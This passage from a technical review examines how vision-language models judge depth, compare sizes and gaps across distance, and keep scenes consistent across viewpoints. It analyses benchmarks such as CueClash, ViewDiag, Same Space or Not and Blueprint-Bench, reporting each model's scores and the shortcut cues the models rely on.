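The cosine is 1 for two identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. A positive total means the model represents "above" similarly to "far". The index was positive for every model listed, ranging from 0.28 to 0.61. It is a poor guide to accuracy on its own, because the original Molmo-7B had the lowest value but got only 35% of the counter questions on EmbSpatial-Bench right.

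How consistently a model used one direction for distance across different pictures was a better guide to its accuracy on counter questions. Min and colleagues measured this consistency on SpatialTunnel and found that it correlated with that accuracy at 0.76 for EmbSpatial-Bench and 0.80 for CV-Bench. Many of the models are versions of the same three, so they are not independent evidence.

An intervention gives more direct evidence that height in the picture affects the answers. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) describes an experiment that flipped the vertical position codes in the vision encoder, so that patches from the top of the picture carried the codes of the bottom but kept their contents. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the flip changed 51.0% of the depth answers that had followed the rule "higher means farther", but only 17.2% of those that had gone against it. Flipping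 left and right changed 16.3% and 27.6% of the same two groups, respectively. The researchers chose this comparison after the fact, but the difference appeared in both models and both halves of the data that they checked.

A model that follows a misleading cue may still have better information. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) could read the correct depth order from models' internal numbers even when the models' answers were wrong.

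### One depth cue at a time

In *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*, Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026) tested whether models can use each depth cue alone. Their dataset, O3-D, shows five objects of the same kind, one of which is nearer or farther away than the other four. That object is smaller if it is nearer and larger if it is farther away, so from a chosen camera position it looks the same size as the others and nothing in the picture reveals its depth. Liu and colleagues then added cues one or two at a time. For example, raising the camera adds height in the frame as a cue, and moving it sideways makes one object overlap another.

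The 12 VLMs scored between 47% and 56% overall, and guessing would score 50%. Depth Anything V2, a specialised depth model, scored 85%. The results for single cues in rendered pictures are more informative than the overall scores.

| Cue | Average of 12 VLMs (%) | GPT-4.1-mini (%) | Depth Anything V2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height in the frame | 53.7 | 72.3 | 99.4 |
| Relative size | 53.6 | 62.8 | 90.8 |
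| Familiar size | 50.4 | 48.5 | 59.0 |
| Haze | 48.6 | 46.6 | 58.5 |
| Texture | 48.8 | 47.9 | 54.3 |
| Light and shadow | 48.9 | 48.8 | 51.2 |
| Occlusion | 48.9 | 49.1 | 47.0 |

GPT-4.1-mini clearly used height in the frame, but its overall score was no better than chance because it also included cues the model couldn't use. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that no model performed above chance is therefore true only of the overall scores. The specialised model was also close to chance on occlusion, shadow and texture, so the VLMs' low scores on those cues may partly reflect how hard the pictures are. Liu and colleagues didn't measure human accuracy on the task, which would help to test this.

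The wording of the questions had a large effect. When the odd object was farther away, LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly 32% of the time if asked whether it was closer or farther, and 85% if asked whether it was behind the others. The higher score came from the model's tendency to say yes, which most of the models shared, and not from better depth perception. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose by only three points with the same change.

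These results provide little evidence about the best current models. Ten of the 12 VLMs are open models with about seven billion parameters or fewer, and the other two are small commercial models from 2025. On ordinary photographs with several cues, the same 12 models averaged 60.5%, still far below Depth Anything V2's 93.8%.

### Distances and proportions

Most VLMs have no built-in way to output a depth map. Rasheed and colleagues therefore asked general-purpose models for surfaces and for points with estimated distances, then converted these into a distance for every pixel. In other cases, a model wrote code that produced the map. These maps can capture the overall layout of a scene but lose detail at the edges of objects, as Astra's did.

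A depth map that puts every pixel at a distance of zero has an AbsRel error of exactly 1, because each estimate is wrong by 100% of the true distance. Three of the six models, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8-Max, did no better, with errors of 1.00, 1.19 and 1.29. They may still have had much of the near-to-far order right, because a few distances that are far too long can dominate the average. Underestimating a pixel's distance adds an error of at most 1, but there is no limit on the error from overestimating it.

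VSI-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of indoor videos, includes questions with numerical answers. Wasi and colleagues list Gemini 1.5 Pro's 45.4% as the best early score. That score covers eight kinds of task, so it doesn't show how far off the model's distance estimates were.

Dan's drawn maps test proportion instead. The models, at low reasoning effort, saw a rendered scene and gave each object's position as seen from above. Dan shifted, rotated and rescaled each map to fit the true one, which removes any error in overall size. On the medium-difficulty scenes, the models put the objects in almost the right depth order, with typical rank correlations of at least 0.94. The proportions were worse. Relative to width, Claude Opus 5.5's maps kept 83% of the true depth, Gemini 3.6 Flash's 63% and GPT-5.5's 61%. On the hard scenes, GPT-5.5's maps kept only 35%, although the rank correlation was still 0.94.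 At that ratio, a row of objects stretching 10 m away from the camera would shrink to 3.5 m.

Models can also be trained on depth data. RoboRefer, which builds on NVILA-Lite-2B, learned from ordinary pictures and from pictures paired with depth measurements. It scored 84.7% on BLINK's relative-depth task, against 64.5% for NVILA-Lite-2B. Min and colleagues caution that RoboRefer also had far more training data than their other small models, so the depth measurements may not explain the whole gain. The task tests depth order, so these scores don't show whether RoboRefer estimates distances in metres more accurately.

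Another approach is to use a specialist model to estimate depth. SpatialRGPT, a VLM built for spatial questions, runs one called Depth Anything in the background. Liu and colleagues left SpatialRGPT out of their comparison because its result would have been equivalent to Depth Anything's. Supplying depth as text can also help; it raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on CueClash from 78% to 89%.

### Whether following a reliable cue is a fault

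A model that follows a cue that is usually right may be making the best use of limited evidence. Suppose that height in the frame gives the right order in 85% of pairs. In one picture it suggests that the chair is nearer, while shadows and texture suggest the lamp. If those other cues are right 80% of the time and the two kinds of evidence err independently, the odds that the chair is nearer are

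(0.85 / 0.15) × (0.20 / 0.80) = 1.4

This is a probability of 59%, so the model should answer that it is the chair. If the other cues were right 95% of the time, the odds for the chair would fall to 0.3 and the model should answer that it is the lamp. Even an ideal observer would therefore do worse on the exceptions when its other evidence was weak. Dan makes a similar point about CueClash, that relying on the cues would be sensible in natural pictures.

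Using the cue becomes a fault when a model relies on it more than its accuracy justifies, or keeps following it where the picture clearly shows that it doesn't apply. On CV-Bench, the three commercial models' answers correlated with the lower-edge cue at 0.73–0.75, and the cue correlated with the truth at 0.71, so the models overused it only slightly. Dan also rendered scenes with objects on pedestals, in which height in the frame gave the wrong answer for 16 pairs. Two of the three models got all 16 right and the other got 15, so they could evidently ignore the cue when the pedestals were easy to see. Qwen2.5-VL-3B could not do the same in SpatialTunnel, where it got only 34% of the counter questions right, which is worse than guessing.

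How much relying on the cue lowers accuracy also depends on where people use the model. Dan's figures imply that Gemini 3.6 Flash gets about 99% of the CV-Bench photographs right when the lower object is nearer and about 77% when it is farther. When a camera faces warehouse shelves, the higher of two boxes is often no farther away, so exceptions to the cue could make up half of the pairs. If they were as hard as those in CV-Bench, the model's accuracy would fall from 96% to about 88%.

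## Layout: comparing sizes, gaps and contacts across depth

In the CueClash scene described earlier, the cube is 132 pixels wide in the picture and the gap is 60, but the cube fits because the gap is wider on the ground (1.85 units against 1.12). Dan showed the picture to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and all three answered that the cube would not fit. They all answered correctly when Dan added a map of the scene from above.

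Depth order isn't enough to answer this question, because a model can use it to infer that the nearer cube looks too big compared with the gap, but not by how much. The model also has to correct for slant, because the gap runs partly away from the camera and so looks narrower than it is. Distance alone could explain the two pixel widths only if the gap were at least two and a half times as far from the camera as the cube.

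CueClash, Dan's single-author preprint from November 2026, tests models on several questions about comparing sizes, gaps and contacts across depth. It did not test GPT-6 Astra, so the results may not hold for that model.

### Five relations and their 2-D cues

Each scene contains four to eight cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on a flat grey floor. Every object has its own colour, so "the red cube" identifies only one object, and random sizes prevent a model from relying on how big such objects usually are. The model reads one statement about the scene and answers true or false. The prompt specifies that the statement concerns real sizes and distances in the scene, not those in the flat picture.

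| Relation | True in the scene if | 2-D cue |
|---|---|---|
| Closer | A's centre is nearer the camera than B's | A covers more pixels |
| Taller | A is taller than B | A is taller in pixels |
| Touching | The surfaces are less than 0.02 units apart | The visible shapes are within 3 pixels of each other |
| Between | C is within 10° of the line from A to B, seen from either end | The centres of the visible shapes pass the same test at 20° |
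| Fits | The gap is wider than the object | The gap spans at least as many pixels as the object |

Dan left out borderline cases, such as objects whose heights differ by less than 25%. Each of the three difficulty levels has 600 statements, 120 per relation. Without the picture, every model scored between 46% and 52%, so the wording doesn't give the answers away.

### The shortcut gap

Because the 2-D cue is right on half of the statements, Dan could measure how far a model's answers follow it:

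shortcut gap = accuracy when the cue is right − accuracy when the cue is wrong

On the medium scenes, GPT-5.5 got 96.0% of the statements right when the cue was right and 61.0% when it was wrong, a gap of 35.0 percentage points. Its answers agreed with the cue on 39% of the statements where the cue was wrong and on 67.5% of all statements. A model that always followed the cue would have a gap of 100 points.

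The gap needs to be read alongside accuracy and a check on difficulty. Even a model that guesses has a gap near zero, so a small gap shows ability only if accuracy is also high. Statements with a misleading cue might also be harder for other reasons, which could produce a large gap even if the model doesn't use the cue.

### Results by model and relation

The table shows the results for the medium scenes at low reasoning effort.

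| | Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all relations (%) | 85.7 | 78.5 | 81.7 |
| Gap, all relations (points) | 21 | 35 | 25 |
| Closer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Taller | 3 | 17 | 17 |
| Touching | 27 | 50 | 18 |
| Between | 45 | 43 | 43 |
| Fits | 32 | 65 | 45 |

The gaps for single relations have margins of error of about 15 points either way, so Opus's gap for height is too small to count as evidence that it uses the cue.

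The zero gaps for "closer" show only that apparent size doesn't affect these models' answers. All the objects stand on the same floor, and in all 480 "closer" statements the nearer object was also the lower one in the picture. A model could therefore judge every statement correctly from the objects' height in the picture.

The horizon may have helped with "taller". For a level camera above a flat floor,

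object height = camera height × object's pixel height / pixels from its base to the horizon

A viewer who knows the camera's height can use the horizon to work out how tall a person is without knowing how far away they are. If the camera is 1.5 m above the floor, a person who is 340 pixels tall with feet 300 pixels below the horizon is 1.5 × 340 / 300 = 1.7 m tall. The horizon is visible in nearly all of the hard scenes and hardly any of the others. The "taller" gaps of GPT-5.5 and Gemini were smallest on the hard scenes, at 13 and 8 points, but those scenes also have a lower camera and no shadows, so the horizon may not be why the gaps were smaller.

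Dan tested six other models at their default settings. Grok 4.7 resembled the three main models, with 76.5% accuracy and a gap of 33 points. The other five, including Qwen3-VL-235B and Llama 4 Maverick, scored between 52% and 70%. Their scores barely improved when they were given the exact position of every object, so their errors are weak evidence of how they use the picture.

### Why "between" and "touching" are hard to interpret

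Dan acknowledges that the gaps for "between" and "touching" may have causes other than the 2-D cue.

The models got only 12–24% of the false "between" statements right when the cue was misleading, compared with 96–100% when the cue was correct. But the third object is 30–60° off the line in every false statement with a misleading cue, and at least 60° off in most of those with a correct cue. The models may have followed the picture, or they may have found it harder to reject an object closer to the line, and no statistical adjustment can separate these explanations.

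The models also use "between" more loosely than the benchmark does. Even with exact ground positions, Opus rejected only 29% of the objects 30–40° off the line. In one explanation of a wrong answer, it described a cube as off the line but still between the other two objects because it was "roughly midway".

There are two kinds of misleading cases for "touching". In the first, two objects touch but a third hides the point of contact. Opus got 10% of these right, GPT-5.5 23% and Gemini 33%, but the picture may not contain enough evidence to tell whether the objects touch. Opus's score rose to 83% when it was told in the prompt that the test contained only clear cases. It could then infer that objects that looked close must be touching, so the higher score is weak evidence that it can see contact.

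In the second kind, the objects overlap in the picture but are apart in the scene. Opus got all 30 right and Gemini got 87%, which suggests the pictures contain enough evidence. GPT-5.5 got only 53%, so its gap for "touching" is at least partly a real weakness.

Without "between" and "touching", the average gaps on the medium scenes fall to 12 points for Opus, 27 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for Gemini. Most of the remaining gap comes from "fits".

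### Two ways to misjudge a gap

"Fits" provides the clearest evidence that the answers follow the picture. Dan adjusted the gaps for clutter, hidden areas, camera height, closeness to the threshold and other signs of difficulty. On the medium scenes, the adjusted gaps were still 24 points for Opus, 56 for GPT-5.5 and 29 for Gemini.

An object that is farther away than a gap can look narrow enough to fit through it when it isn't. A model can correct this error by scaling each pixel width by its distance. An object that would fit can also look too wide, usually because the gap slants away from the camera. To correct that error, the model must also account for the slant.

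Dan compared the models with a simple program that corrects for distance but not for slant. Each row of the table covers 30 statements about the medium scenes.

| Accuracy (%) | Program | Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits and looks as if it fits | 97 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Too wide and looks too wide | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Too wide but looks as if it fits | 93 | 83 | 47 | 43 |
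| Fits but looks too wide | 3 | 53 | 20 | 57 |

Opus handles distance fairly well and struggles mostly with slant. GPT-5.5 and Gemini often fail even when they only need to correct for distance. When the cue misleads, GPT-5.5 gets 33% of the "fits" statements right, which is worse than guessing.

High reasoning effort helped, but Dan ran each model only once at that setting. The "fits" gap fell from 32 to 10 points for Opus, from 65 to 43 for GPT-5.5 and from 45 to 30 for Gemini, although Gemini's change could be due to chance. GPT-5.5's accuracy on the misleading "fits" statements rose from 33% to 57%. Across all five relations, the gaps fell by only 5 to 10 points. Opus's gaps for "between" and "touching" barely changed.

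### Size constancy in other models

Correcting for distance is part of size constancy, the ability to perceive an object's size as stable when its distance changes. A car 100 m away looks tiny in a photograph, but people still see it as full-sized.

In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 155 models, the strongest from the generation of GPT-4o and o1. Most tasks used photographs or videos, and some came from classic psychology experiments. The models averaged 58% on size, 59% on colour under changing light and 72% on shape seen from different angles.

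Larger models did better at comparing sizes. The trend line rises 13 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, from about 56% at 7 billion to 69% at 70 billion. It accounts for only 31% of the variation between models, and larger models often differ in their training too, so parameter count alone may not explain the improvement.

These results support Dan's finding that comparing sizes across distances is difficult for VLMs. They also suggest that not all models have this difficulty, since o1 got 91% of all the tasks right. But a model that scores highly on ordinary photographs may not do so on CueClash. It can recognise a distant car and use the usual size of cars to judge its size, whereas the coloured shapes in CueClash have no usual size. None of the tasks Sun and colleagues describe requires comparing an object with a slanted gap.

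The exact figures also need some caution because Sun and colleagues report them inconsistently. They give the number of experiments as 236 in one place and 253 in another. They write that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored above 90%, but the scores in their table are 84.3% and 78.8%.

### Finding the step that fails

A model that gives a wrong answer about a gap might have misjudged the pixel widths, misjudged the distances, failed to combine the two, or misunderstood what "fits" means. Dan tested these possibilities by giving the models more and more of the information they would otherwise have to work out.

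Each cell in the table gives three gaps: one for all relations, one for "fits" and one for "between". All results are for the medium scenes at low reasoning effort.

| What the model received | Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 21 / 32 / 45 | 35 / 65 / 43 | 25 / 45 / 43 |
| Picture, pixel measurements | 15 / 15 / 33 | 31 / 68 / 30 | 24 / 42 / 37 |
| Picture, pixel measurements, camera depths | 16 / 10 / 33 | 22 / 17 / 28 | 22 / 20 / 37 |
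| Picture, map from above | 4 / – / – | 5 / – / – | 5 / – / – |
| Ground coordinates only | 6 / 0 / 28 | 6 / 0 / 23 | 4 / −2 / 10 |
| Ground coordinates and exact definitions | 0 / −2 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The pixel measurements list each object's box, its centre, the point where it meets the ground and how much of it is visible. They made little difference to the "fits" gaps of GPT-5.5 and Gemini but halved Opus's gap. This is surprising because Opus drew almost perfect boxes around objects when Dan asked it only to measure them. It may not take such measurements when it answers a question about the scene.

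Pixel measurements alone aren't enough to answer most questions about gaps between objects. A program that read the same text as the models got only 65% of the "fits" statements right. When the text also gave each object's distance from the camera, the program got 97% right and the models' score gaps fell to 10–20 points. Most of the models' "fits" errors therefore arise when they extract widths and distances from the picture, before the final comparison.

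The picture may also interfere with how the models use the measurements. When Dan gave them the pixel measurements without the picture, the "fits" gap fell to −3 points for Opus, 42 for GPT-5.5 and 18 for Gemini. All three models did better without the picture.

The models have a different problem with "between." Pixel measurements and camera depths determine every answer, but the models' gaps stayed at 28–37 points. In another test, the models received the exact definition and the pixel where each object meets the ground. They measured the angles in the flat picture instead of on the ground, and GPT-5.5's answers matched those flat angles 99.2% of the time. The models could convert pixels to ground positions, but they didn't do so until Dan also supplied the formula. With it, Opus and GPT-5.5 got at least 99% right and Gemini 92%.

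The map from above removed most of the overall gap and raised accuracy to 92–93%. Ground coordinates had a similar effect, and coordinates with exact definitions raised accuracy to 99.0% for Opus, 100% for GPT-5.5 and 99.5% for Gemini. This last test shows that the models can apply the five relations once they know where everything is, but it doesn't measure spatial ability because it reduces each question to arithmetic. Dan concludes that the models fail when working out the layout from the picture, and the evidence for "fits" supports this well.

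### The maps that the models draw

The maps the models drew from the pictures keep most of the depth order but compress the distances from front to back.

The picture also compresses depth. A map made by copying the pixel positions where the objects meet the ground would keep 61% of the true depth relative to width in the medium scenes, but only 30% in the hard scenes, where the camera is lower.

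The constancy index measures how much of this squeezing a model undoes:

constancy index = ln(m / c) / ln(1 / c)

Here m is the share of depth that the model's map keeps, c is the share that a copy of the picture keeps, and ln is the natural logarithm. A copy scores 0 and an undistorted map scores 1. Opus's maps of the medium scenes typically keep 83% of the depth, and a copy keeps 61%, so the index is about ln(0.83 / 0.61) / ln(1 / 0.61) = 0.62. Dan calculated the index for each scene separately and found a median of 0.60.

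| | Index, medium scenes | Index, hard scenes | Share of squeezing corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.58 |

The last column shows why Gemini's maps of the medium scenes look like copies of the picture, even though Gemini corrects the squeezing almost as much as Opus does. Gemini then shrinks every map by a further factor of 0.78 from front to back. In the medium scenes, the correction raises the depth from 61% to 81% of its true value, and the shrinking brings it back down to 63%.

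People also correct for perspective only partly, which Robert Thouless described in 1931 and called phenomenal regression. Dan also cites a 1999 study by Loomis and Philbeck in which people used one eye to judge the shapes of objects on the ground. From one of its figures, Dan estimates a constancy index of about 0.5, close to Opus's. The comparison is rough, because those people looked at real scenes and nobody has yet tested people on the CueClash pictures. Still, it means that an index below 1 doesn't prove a fault specific to VLMs.

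The maps don't fully explain the wrong answers. For the misleading "fits" statements, the maps and answers were only weakly related, even though a model that drew a gap too narrow should also have answered that the object wouldn't fit. A model may answer a true-or-false question without working out a full map first.

Dan also gave each model its own map as text. The models read the maps perfectly. Stretching the maps to restore some of the lost depth reduced the "fits" gaps by 10 to 17 points but made almost no difference to "between". Squeezed depth can therefore cause some errors about gaps, but it is unclear how often it does when a model answers straight from the picture.

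### Distances between objects in photographs

CV-Bench includes questions about which of two objects in a real photograph is closer to a third. The 2-D cue, distance in pixels, can mislead. In a street scene, for example, a distant lorry may appear right beside a nearby pedestrian.

The cue was right in 80% of the 600 photographs and wrong in 119 of them.

| | Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
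|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 95.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Shortcut gap (points) | 19 | 48 | 28 |
| Wrong cue followed (% of 119) | 20 | 48 | 31 |

These gaps are larger than the 10 to 22 points the same models showed for depth order. GPT-5.5 relied too heavily on the cue. Its answers correlated with the cue at 0.79, although the cue correlated with the truth at only 0.60.

More than half of the 119 photographs are street scenes from one source, nuScenes. Without them, the gap falls to 26 points for GPT-5.5 and is 22 for Opus and 17 for Gemini. Dan did not adjust the gaps for difficulty and treats them as an upper bound on the cue's influence. CV-Bench has no questions about "taller", "touching", "between" or "fits", so these remain untested on photographs.

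### What probes found in two open models

The three main models are closed, so Dan used two small open ones, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, to see whether information about the layout reaches the language model. A probe of the 4B model's activations accounted for 93% of the variation in the objects' depth within each scene, but the model's own maps kept only 25% of the true depth relative to width. Nearly all of the 8B model's maps put the far objects at the near end, probably because the model had copied the rows of the picture.

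This comparison favours the probes, because Dan trained them on the true layouts and the models drew their maps without such training. The probes also don't show that the models infer more than the picture contains, because a separate program using only exact pixel measurements accounted for 95% of the variation in depth. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) describes a similar mismatch for surface slant, which a probe could extract from the image tokens but the models' answers did not reflect.

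Dan then changed the internal numbers to swap the depths of two objects, using a change four times as large as the swap required. In the middle layers, this reversed 7–9% of the answers about which object was closer, compared with 2–3% for a random change of similar size, so the models make some use of this information. But farther objects are also higher in these pictures, so the experiment can't show whether the models use depth itself or height in the frame.

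The two models' results are also weak evidence about why the larger models misjudge gaps. The two models scored only 53% and 56% when Dan gave them ground coordinates, and neither had a clear shortcut gap for "fits".

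## Viewpoint: recognising one scene from several cameras

When a camera moves around a room, objects shift and change size in the picture, and some disappear from view while others appear, although nothing in the room has changed. Viewpoint consistency is the ability to keep track of what stays the same. A model with this ability gives the same correct answer about a fixed fact, such as the distance between a lamp and a door, from every view that shows enough evidence. It also detects differences between pictures that can't be due to the camera.

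A model's answers can be consistent and still be wrong. If it answers "2 m" for five photographs of a lamp and a door that are 3 m apart, and also for two objects 8 m apart, it is probably giving a habitual answer whatever the picture shows. Researchers call this insensitivity to evidence.

### The same answer whatever the picture shows

Bhat and Yamasaki (2026), in *Consistent Yet Wrong*, built a test called ViewDiag to tell the two apart. It has 1,308 questions about 176 pairs of objects in rendered rooms, real rooms and streets. Each pair appears in 2 to 10 views, averaging 7.4. The model estimates the distance in metres between the two objects, and the true distance is the same in every view.

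The test combines how wrong a model is with how often it repeats itself:

evidence sensitivity score = average error in metres × share of answers that are the model's most common answer

A lower score is better, despite the metric's name. Qwen2-VL-7B was wrong by 6.42 m on average and gave the same distance 40.1% of the time, so its score is 6.42 × 0.401 ≈ 2.58.

| Model | Average error (m) | Most common answer (% of answers) | Score |
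|---|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth (specialised depth model) | 4.59 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| DepthLM (VLM adapted for depth) | 5.77 | 3.9 | 0.23 |
| InternVL3-8B | 6.22 | 19.4 | 1.21 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 6.40 | 29.7 | 1.90 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.42 | 40.1 | 2.58 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 7.79 | 55.5 | 4.32 |

LLaVA gave the same distance for more than half of the questions, although they cover 176 different pairs, so it is very unlikely that it was responding to what the pictures showed. The average errors combine settings with very different results. Qwen2-VL-7B was off by about 1 m in the real rooms and by almost 17 m in the streets.

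The score has two weaknesses. It counts repeated answers across the whole test, but viewpoint consistency concerns different views of one pair. A model that rounds to the nearest metre will repeat itself more often even if it bases every answer on the picture. The score also rewards varied answers whether or not they are correct. A program that produced random distances would almost never repeat an answer and would score close to zero.

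ZoeDepth's result illustrates the second problem. Bhat and Yamasaki also calculated how many different answers each model effectively used, and ZoeDepth used about 450. A model that gave one fixed answer for each pair couldn't use more than 176, so ZoeDepth must have given different distances for the same pair in different views, although the differences may be small. Its lower average error is better evidence of ability than the variety of its answers.

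Bhat and Yamasaki then examined the internal states of three of the models, using pairs of views for which a model gave the same answer. In Qwen2-VL-7B and DepthLM, the internal states differed between the two views in all 512 pairs they sampled. Bhat and Yamasaki call this "decision collapse" because different internal states lead to one answer, but a model that understood the scene would also behave this way, since the distance is the same in both pictures. The result for SpatialRGPT is more worrying because its internal states were almost identical for different views, which suggests that much of what changed in the picture had been lost by that point.

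The study appeared in June 2026 but tested only older open models, so its numbers say little about the best current ones.

### Finding the picture that doesn't belong

*Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October on a harder version of the problem. Each of its 1,000 questions shows four pictures of a virtual room from different camera positions, one of them taken after the room was edited. The model must find the edited picture and explain its choice, with no hint about what has changed.

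With only two pictures, a model could notice a disagreement but couldn't tell which picture showed the original room. Two more pictures make it possible to tell. In one question, a basketball appears in pictures B and D but not in A or C. Only A contradicts the others, because it shows the ball's place empty, while in C that place is outside the frame.

Reviewers checked that at least two of the unedited pictures showed the evidence needed to identify the edited one. They also removed questions that a model could answer by listing the objects in each picture or by comparing nearly identical views. Ten people who had not helped design the test then answered 100 questions each.

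| Edit (number of questions) | GPT-6 Astra Pro (%) | Astra Pro, with valid explanation (%) | Other five models (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped (101) | 92.1 | 85.1 | 22.8–58.4 | 97.0 |
| Object's identity or appearance changed (101) | 83.2 | 78.2 | 15.8–56.4 | 97.0 |
| Room mirrored (101) | 64.4 | 56.4 | 19.8–24.8 | 95.0 |
| Object deleted (101) | 61.4 | 57.4 | 22.8–42.6 | 98.0 |
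| Object moved (250) | 27.2 | 20.4 | 12.0–16.0 | 71.6 |
| Object rotated (346) | 7.2 | 5.2 | 5.2–9.5 | 76.0 |
| All (1,000) | 39.7 | 34.9 | 14.3–24.2 | 83.3 |

The other models were GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5.

Astra Pro's overall score is low mainly because questions about moved and rotated objects make up 60% of the test. It got 16% of those questions right, while people got 74%. On the other four kinds of edit, it got 75% right and people got 97%. A test with a different mix of edits would give a very different total.

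When two objects are swapped, a model can detect the change by noting, for example, that the lamp is on the desk in three pictures and on the shelf in the fourth. A chair that has moved half a metre may still be next to the same objects, so the model must work out whether the chair or only the camera has moved. To detect a rotation, it must compare which way the object faces relative to the room, although each camera shows the object from a different side. The rotations were large, ranging from 30° to 90°.

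The stricter score counts a right choice only if the explanation gives real and sufficient evidence. Claude Opus 5 screened the explanations, but human reviewers judged every one. Across all six models, 30% of the right choices lacked proper support because the model had invented a change or its explanation was too vague. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest score for rotations, 9.5%, but this fell to 1.2% when a valid explanation was required. People gave no explanations, so their 83.3% should be compared with Astra Pro's 39.7%, not its stricter score of 34.9%.

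### Why scores fall below chance

Random guessing would get 25% of the questions right, or about 87 of the 346 rotations, but Astra Pro got only 25 of them right. Bad luck can't explain such a large shortfall, so something must be biasing the model towards the wrong pictures.

Cao and colleagues deliberately included a distractor in many questions, an unedited picture that looks out of place because of where the camera stands. The camera's position may hide an object that the other pictures show, or reveal part of the room that they don't. A model that spotted the real change in 7% of the questions and chose the distractor in all the others would score 7%.

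A preliminary study of 100 questions supports this explanation. Without distractors, the models' wrong choices were spread fairly evenly over the three unedited pictures. When a distractor was included, its share of the errors was more than 30 percentage points higher than that of either other wrong picture. There may be other causes too, because answers in the wrong format also counted as wrong.

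Cao and colleagues also tried a simple rule that picks the picture least similar to the other three, using 17 vision encoders. It scored 17–22% overall and 5–10% on swaps. Astra Pro scored 92% on swaps, so it doesn't just follow this rule. On rotations, however, the rule scored 12–23%, better than any of the six VLMs.

Another part of the preliminary study replaced the distractor with a clear frontal view of the original scene. Astra Pro then got every swap and deletion right, and its score on moved objects rose from below 30% to above 60%. Models can therefore detect many of these changes when one picture shows the original scene clearly. The replacement both removed a misleading picture and added a helpful one, so the result can't show which mattered more.

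The test is harder than a random set of room photographs would be. Cao and colleagues used early models' mistakes to design the distractors, which probably lowered the scores of similar models. The low scores show that viewpoint can badly mislead these models, but they don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use.

### Camera data and training

A model given each camera's position could locate an object by drawing lines on a floor plan. Suppose a chair lies on the line from a camera at (0, 0) through (1, 1), and also on the line from a second camera at (4, 0) through (3, 1). The lines cross at (2, 2), so the chair is there. If the line from a third camera misses that point by half a metre, one of the pictures shows the chair in a different place, and the fourth picture can reveal which one. Without camera positions, the model must first infer them from walls, windows and furniture.

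To test how much this matters, Cao and colleagues gave Astra Pro advice on comparing the pictures, with and without exact camera data. They used 100 questions from the main test.

| Right answers | Advice only | Advice and camera data |
|---|---|---|
| Moved (20 questions) | 4 | 14 |
| Rotated (18) | 3 | 7 |
| Deleted (12) | 3 | 9 |
| Identity or appearance changed (17) | 10 | 13 |
| Mirrored (15) | 6 | 6 |
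| Swapped (18) | 14 | 12 |
| All (100) | 40 | 61 |

Almost half of the improvement came from moved objects, and all 14 correct answers about them had valid explanations. This suggests that Astra Pro can often detect whether an object has moved when given the camera positions. Answers about rotations improved less, perhaps because camera positions help to locate an object but the model must still determine which way it faces. The numbers are small, so only the change for moved objects is clear.

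Astra Pro originally answered 24 of these 100 questions correctly, but that score is a poor baseline because Cao and colleagues chose the questions partly based on which ones it had got right or wrong. Some of its 76 errors may have been bad luck, so it would probably have scored higher on a simple rerun.

Inferring the geometry from the pictures worked less well than being given it. Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, built rough 3-D reconstructions of the rooms and got 47 questions right, including only 3 of the 20 about moved objects. Other methods, such as the one in *Seek-and-View Reasoning for Multi-View Spatial Understanding* (2026), have the model look for the relevant views.

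Training can also help. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 700 of the questions and tested it on 201 others from different rooms. Training on the right answers alone raised its score from 21.9% to 33.3%. Adding explanations of what had changed raised it to 41.8%, though this second gain could be due to chance (p = 0.064). On rotations, the model trained with explanations got 58% right, far more than Astra Pro on the full test.

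These results don't show that the small model learned to recognise a room from any angle. Always choosing the most common letter in the test set would have scored 29.4%, not much less than the model scored when trained on answers alone. Cao and colleagues also asked each question with the pictures in four different orders. A model that had found the edited picture should choose it in any order, but the model trained with explanations was right in all four for only 11.9% of the questions. It may also have learned how this test alters its rooms, which wouldn't help with real photographs.

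### Floor plans from photographs

Models do much better when they combine many views into a rough plan. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model looks at about 20 photographs of an apartment and draws its floor plan. It does this for 50 apartments in turn and can keep notes on what it has learned. On the leaderboard of 28 October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon matched the human score of 0.586. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.544, Claude Opus 5.5 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra 0.497. GPT-5.5 was one of the three best models when the benchmark came out in May and scores 0.362, so progress has been fast.

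The scale runs from 0 for a random plan to 1 for a perfect one, so a score of 0.586 leaves both people and models plenty of room for improvement. People drew plans for only 12 of the 50 apartments, so the tie could disappear if those 12 were unusually hard or easy.

Half of the score depends on which rooms connect to which. The benchmark divides the number of connections found in both the drawn plan and the true plan by the number found in either. If an apartment has five connections and a model finds four but adds a false one, it gets 4 / 6 = 0.67 for this part. The rest depends on the number of rooms and doors, how many doors each room has, how connected the plan is overall and, for 5%, orientation.

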